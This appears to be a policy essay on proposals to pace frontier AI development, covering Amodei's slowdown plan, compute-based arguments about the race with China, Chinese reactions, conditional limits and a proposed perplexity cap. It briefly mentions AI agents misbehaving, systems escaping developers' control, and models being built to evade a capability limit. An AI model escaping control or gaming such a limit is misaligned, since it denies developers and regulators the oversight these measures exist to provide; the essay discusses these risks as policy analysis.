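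Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September, and Garekar counts leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. A leading company might well favor a rule that preserved its lead. But a limit on the most capable models would restrict that company first, so self-interest explains only part of Amodei's position.

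President Trump refused, saying he wanted to keep the lead over China, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Superville and Tang report that he also thought winning would help to address the risks. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president". Winning could protect Americans from a hostile government's AI, but it would not protect them from American systems that escape their developers' control, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an American company.

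CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that House Speaker Mike Johnson shared Trump's worry about losing the country's edge, and that a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess of several weeks until members had passed AI safeguards. Garekar thought major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

### The compute argument

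Parrack's October paper for Forethought is the most detailed case that the United States can slow AI development without too much harm to its national security. Parrack examines "pacing", which means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and considers only its effect on national security.

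The argument that one country could slow down alone begins with the claim that haste causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A developer that avoids such setbacks might lose little time by going more slowly. This is plausible, but it is the least certain part of the argument, because a cap on compute would not necessarily prevent the mistakes that caused the setbacks.

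Parrack also wants to use the time to protect American laboratories from spies. A country that gives up two months of progress to secure its models could end up with a more dependable lead.

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer's 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research 1.9 times as fast. If that is right, the American developer could match the Chinese company with only 29 per cent of its own compute. With 57 per cent, it would have twice as much compute as its competitor and do research about 1.4 times as fast, and it could spend the rest on safety and security.

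Compute also determines how much AI a country can put to work. Suppose the United States has nine units and China one, and each spends half a unit on research. The Americans then have 8.5 units left to run AI in companies and the armed forces, and the Chinese have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack argues that this gap would matter even if the two countries' models were about equally good.

The estimate of research speed doesn't fit the recent past very well. An American developer working 1.9 times as fast would do almost 23 months of Chinese research in a year, so the American lead should be growing by about 11 months a year, but the whole lead is still less than a year. Either more compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers make up the difference by copying.

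If Chinese companies keep up mainly by copying American ones, slowing American developers would slow them too. *America First*, a Substack essay, makes this argument about open models from the rest of the world, and admits that it is speculation. It adds that American companies could delay making new capabilities public without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. A company that only copies could catch up with the leader but not overtake it. But Chinese companies also do their own research, and nobody knows how fast they would progress with less to copy.

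Parrack considers three ways the argument from compute could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the largest American developer had a quarter of the country's compute, it would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China, but the American advantage in research speed would fall from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. Pooling would also take chips from Chinese companies' customers. The United States would have less room to slow down, but it would still have some.

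It would do far more damage if export controls failed, because the whole case depends on the compute ratio. If the United States slowed its own research while selling China enough chips to approach parity, it would lose its advantages in both research and compute. A pacing law is therefore much safer alongside strict chip controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backed three bills on chips in his second essay as part of his answer to worries about China.

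Parrack's last objection is that the United States could lose the lead by accident, perhaps because it misjudged how good China's unreleased models were. At 1.9 times the Chinese speed, an American developer that found itself two months behind could catch up in a little over two months. But Parrack's figure assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. A Chinese company with better models would also have better AI researchers, so the American speed advantage would be smaller and catching up would take longer. Faster recursive self-improvement would make such a mistake more dangerous, so the United States would have to keep a larger lead.

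### A gift to China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the AI race: publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan calls for tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and Leavy fears that developing countries will come to depend on Chinese technology.

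His point about open weights is a weak objection to a limit on only the most capable models, since the leading American developers already keep most of those closed. If the United States slowed work on those models, its developers could still release open-weight models as good as Qwen.

His point about superintelligence depends on how much being first is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It isn't obvious how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

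Rohit Krishnan, in an essay on Strange Loop Canon, uses a decision tree to show where these disagreements lead. The first question is whether recursive self-improvement will happen, and the later questions depend on the answer.

| Recursive self-improvement? | State of the race | Krishnan's verdict on a rule that slows development |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Close, so every month matters | Disaster |
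| Yes | The United States has a lasting advantage, and the quality of models matters most | There is time for safety work, and being six months slower might be fine |
| No | General models decide the winner, and the American compute advantage lasts | The rule costs almost nothing |
| No | General models decide the winner, but China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| No | The use of AI decides the winner | It depends on whether the rule also obstructs use |

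A pacing law is meant to slow development, so it falls in the first row if AI improves itself and the race is close. Krishnan gave little weight to recursive self-improvement without human involvement. That view looks weaker now than when he wrote, because Anthropic has since said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

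The race is close if measured by the best models and much less close if measured by total compute, which is why Parrack and Leavy can look at the same two countries and reach opposite conclusions. A reader of Krishnan's essay commented that the first developer to start recursive self-improvement might lose to one that started a few months later but improved faster. In that case, the months lost by slowing down would matter less than the compute and methods each side had at the start.

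Krishnan's tree also has no branch in which AI escapes its developer's control, though it counts the harm from losing to China. Loss of control is Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. Recursive self-improvement makes both dangers worse, so it can't settle the question on its own.

### How China sees a slowdown

Chinese officials said nothing about the American calls for a slowdown in June and July, but they reacted within days to Amodei's September essay. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". The commerce ministry took it as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

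Sheehan and Zhuang point out that most of this criticism concerned Amodei's remarks about China and his plan to hold back its companies with export controls, and had little to do with pacing itself. They argue that if someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained to the Global Times that Amodei accepts he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models in the meantime.

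Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection outside the government. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was practical. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about the dangers of frontier models and interested in pacing as one response. These conversations don't establish how widespread such views are or whether China's leaders share them, but they are evidence against the common American assumption that no one in Beijing would consider a slowdown.

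In September the two governments arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and in November Trump and Xi Jinping made a statement on joint guardrails. Neither step limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### Would China follow?

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. A three-month pause that China ignored would use up an estimated third to half of the American lead.

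Arms control offers mixed evidence about whether one side's restraint encourages the other's. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. But when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 for about a year and a half, the United States kept testing. After President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme.

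Gorbachev matched Bush's cuts when his own government already wanted to reduce its arsenal. If that is the usual pattern, an American slowdown would help most when China's leaders were already worried about losing control of AI and needed a reason to act. This is possible, given the private interest that Sheehan and Zhuang describe, but nothing yet suggests it is likely. The Soviet biological programme showed that a government can accept restraint in public and ignore it in secret, which would be easier with software than with missiles.

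The chip controls in Amodei's plan give the United States room to slow down, but they are also what Chinese officials resent most about the proposal. Loosening them might make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, but it would leave Washington much worse off if Beijing then cheated. An American government could offer to relax the controls later in return for limits it could verify, but it would be hard to bargain with them while promising never to give them up.

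### Conditional limits

A country or company that fears acting alone can make its restraint depend on what others do. Some companies' safety policies already work this way. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause.

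Such clauses protect a careful company from careless competitors, but they can also spread carelessness. If one Chinese developer released a dangerous model, two American companies could weaken their safeguards in response, and each could then cite the other as justification. A promise to tighten safeguards when competitors do would have the opposite effect, because it would give competitors who wanted more safety a reason to move first.

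Governments can write the same kind of condition into law. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the harmful chemicals had joined. It took effect in 1989. But if a condition requires every rival to join, any one of them can block it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, needs 44 named countries to ratify it and still has not taken effect.

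Congress could cap the compute used for AI research once the president certified that China had a comparable cap, and lift the limit if China violated its own. This would avoid a unilateral loss, but it would not improve safety until China acted. A law that combined unilateral and conditional limits might work better. Amodei would let a government agency extend the waiting period well beyond 90 days. A law could start with a waiting period short enough for the United States to keep its lead, and allow a much longer one only if China adopted its own.

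On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested different conditions. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

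They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is ten. Better models have lower scores. The test is inexpensive and doesn't need an expert to mark the answers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became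 more dangerous.

Gaming is an even bigger problem between countries. Embedded evaluators could catch an American company that manipulated its score. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model, but American evaluators have no access to models that Chinese companies haven't released.
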